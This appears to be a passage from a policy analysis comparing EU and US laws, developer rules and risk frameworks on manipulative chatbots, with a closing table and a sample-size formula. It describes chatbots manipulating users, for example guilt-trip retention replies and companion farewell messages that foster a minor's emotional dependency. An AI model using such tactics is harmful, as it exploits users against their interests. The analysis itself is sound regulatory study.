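The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is much more likely to cover Reply B. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken. Deciding whether to cancel a contract counts as one. The European Commission notes in its guidelines on the AI Act that the directive doesn't require proof that a consumer's behaviour actually changed or that the harm was significant, so a €10 loss is enough.

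The average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, but the Court of Justice accepts that they may have cognitive biases. An authority uses its own judgment about how a typical consumer would react, helped by behavioural research where there is any, and doesn't have to show that Reply B sways a particular percentage of users. The Court has also held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. This could apply to a version of Reply A that lists everything the user would lose and hides what she would save.

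The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority needn't consider their effect. Several of these resemble manipulative cues. Traders may not falsely claim that an offer will end very soon, or make materially inaccurate claims about the danger to a consumer's personal security if she doesn't buy. They also may not use the guilt appeal of telling her explicitly that their job or livelihood is at risk unless she buys.

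Consumer law is also narrower because it protects people only in their dealings with traders, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that a political campaign uses to frighten voters. Article 5 of the AI Act could cover it if the harm were serious enough.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The proposal keeps the directive's substance and adds nearly twenty more specific obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would ban dark patterns, which The Brussels Times describes as tricks that push people into decisions "they might not otherwise make" (*EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony,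 Esposito and colleagues welcome parts of the proposal but leave open whether it would protect consumers well from AI agents.

### Laws for companion chatbots

Another proposed EU law, the KIDS Act of September 2026, deals more directly with relationships with chatbots. If minors can use a companion or general-purpose chatbot, its provider would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The chatbot also couldn't reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it.

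This test doesn't require evidence of what the child would otherwise have done, or that any single message be manipulative. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) gives the example of a companion that tells a lonely child it missed them and promises always to be there. Over months, the child could come to rely on it instead of other people. Roeingh objects that the proposal doesn't make clear where ordinary attachment ends and dependency begins, although providers would have to predict before release whether a product would cross that line. A provider could compare children who use different versions of a chatbot over several months, but it would first need an agreed measure of dependency.

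In the United States, the early state laws mostly require disclosure and precautions against suicide. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. A draft of SB 243 would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging use, but legislators removed that part before passing the law. Users can sue under SB 243 without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*), but they have to show an injury.

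Washington State's HB 2225 (2026) comes closer to covering the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. For users who are minors, it requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", such as simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation. Much of the evidence could come from the conversation itself, and nobody would have to show that the minor stayed. The law's examples fit "Please don't leave, I need you!" much better than "I want to say one more thing", even though the second message kept people in the chat longer.

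### Developers' rules for how models behave

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in its current form in January 2026, treats manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, but permits appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Under the constitution, companies that use Claude can restrict its topics or give it a persona, but they can't have it manipulate users against their own interests by creating false urgency, making threats or exploiting emotions.

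Reply B breaks these rules whether or not the user stays. A reviewer can show this from the reply and the facts about former users, without a control group or proof of harm. The reply about a real password leak would pass, even though it is likely to frighten the reader.

The constitution also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This warning sign would miss an open guilt trip, but the requirement that appeals be accurate and relevant covers that case.

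OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, puts more weight on whose goal the model is pursuing. An assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and emphasising them selectively, so the rule could cover an accurate but one-sided reply with no emotional appeal. Read alone, however, the rule does not cover goals set by the company using the model, such as keeping subscribers. Those have to be covered by other parts of the Model Spec, including a general commitment that OpenAI's models should never be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

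In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people, which discourages replies that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A reviewer would often need to read many conversations to detect a breach, for the same reason that Roeingh's example is hard to judge from one message.

These documents state how the models should behave, and developers use them in training, but they are weak evidence of what the models do. A court might treat them as evidence of what a developer knew it ought to prevent. However, a user can't collect damages from a model because its shaming reply violated its constitution.

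### Developers' risk thresholds

Companies also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, at which they are supposed to add safeguards or delay a release. Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where the misuse could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. A high rate of guilt appeals wouldn't show that a model had reached this threshold. Google DeepMind would need evidence that the model's manipulation works, such as the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, and an argument that effects found in experiments with small bonuses and petitions would carry over to something like an election.

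The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 for complying with parts of the AI Act, has a similar focus. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This definition excludes the subscription app but could include a campaign made entirely of accurate, carefully targeted arguments, which would not count as manipulation under most of the philosophical theories.

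OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had listed it as one of four risks, and the highest risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category when it decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

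Critics told *Fortune* that the decision was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, argued that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people under authoritarian governments.

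Most of the harm from a manipulative chatbot would probably be gradual and spread over many people, so OpenAI has a point that a framework built for sudden catastrophes is a poor fit. But its substitutes, the Model Spec and misuse investigations, don't require OpenAI to find out how persuasive a new model is before release. The Model Spec governs how a model should treat people, and investigations begin after someone has misused it. The EU code partly fills this gap, because OpenAI has signed it.

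### Rules about methods and rules about outcomes

The rules differ most in what someone has to prove. The table applies them to Reply B, again assuming the app is an ordinary subscription service for adults.

| Rule | What someone has to show | Does Reply B break it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, impaired decisions and likely significant harm | No, the harm is too small |
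| EU consumer law | A misleading or aggressive practice likely to change an average consumer's decision | Probably |
| Washington's HB 2225 | A manipulative engagement technique aimed at a minor by a companion chatbot | No, it protects minors who use companions |
| Claude's constitution | An appeal that exploits a weakness, or isn't accurate and relevant | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | The capability to change beliefs and behaviour with severe harm | No |

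A rule against manipulative methods applies even when an attempt fails, so an authority can act before the company sends the same message to someone more susceptible. But it is hard to agree on which methods count as manipulative. A company facing a €35 million fine could fairly object to labels like Google DeepMind's, on which experts and laypeople agreed no better than chance.

People agree more when applying narrower rules, as with the six farewell tactics in the companion-app audit. The consumer-law blacklist has the same advantage, since it is easier to decide whether a trader said his job was at risk than whether he exploited guilt. But specific rules are easy to get around, because a company that can't mention its employees' jobs can instead mention how sad the chatbot will be.

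A rule about outcomes is harder to evade by rewording, because it covers any tactic that does enough damage. It also leaves harmless exaggerations alone. But it needs an experiment or something close to one, and small effects require a lot of people. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who stay after each reply, an experiment with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs roughly

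*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people in each group. Detecting a rise from 40% to 55% takes about 170 people per group, whereas a rise from 40% to 42% takes about 9,500. A large app could run the second experiment in an afternoon, but a regulator would need the app's cooperation or a legal power to demand its records. Even then, the result would show that people stayed, and the regulator would still have to prove that staying harmed them.

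Article 5 of the AI Act requires proof of both method and outcome, which is defensible for the Act's largest fines but makes the article poorly suited to everyday manipulation. Rules about methods suit developers better, because a developer can correct a doubtful reply without accusing anyone of an offence. For ordinary commercial chatbots, consumer law seems the best compromise among these rules. It bans a few well-defined tactics outright, and authorities judge the rest by their likely effect on a decision, so they could act against Reply B before it seriously harmed anyone.
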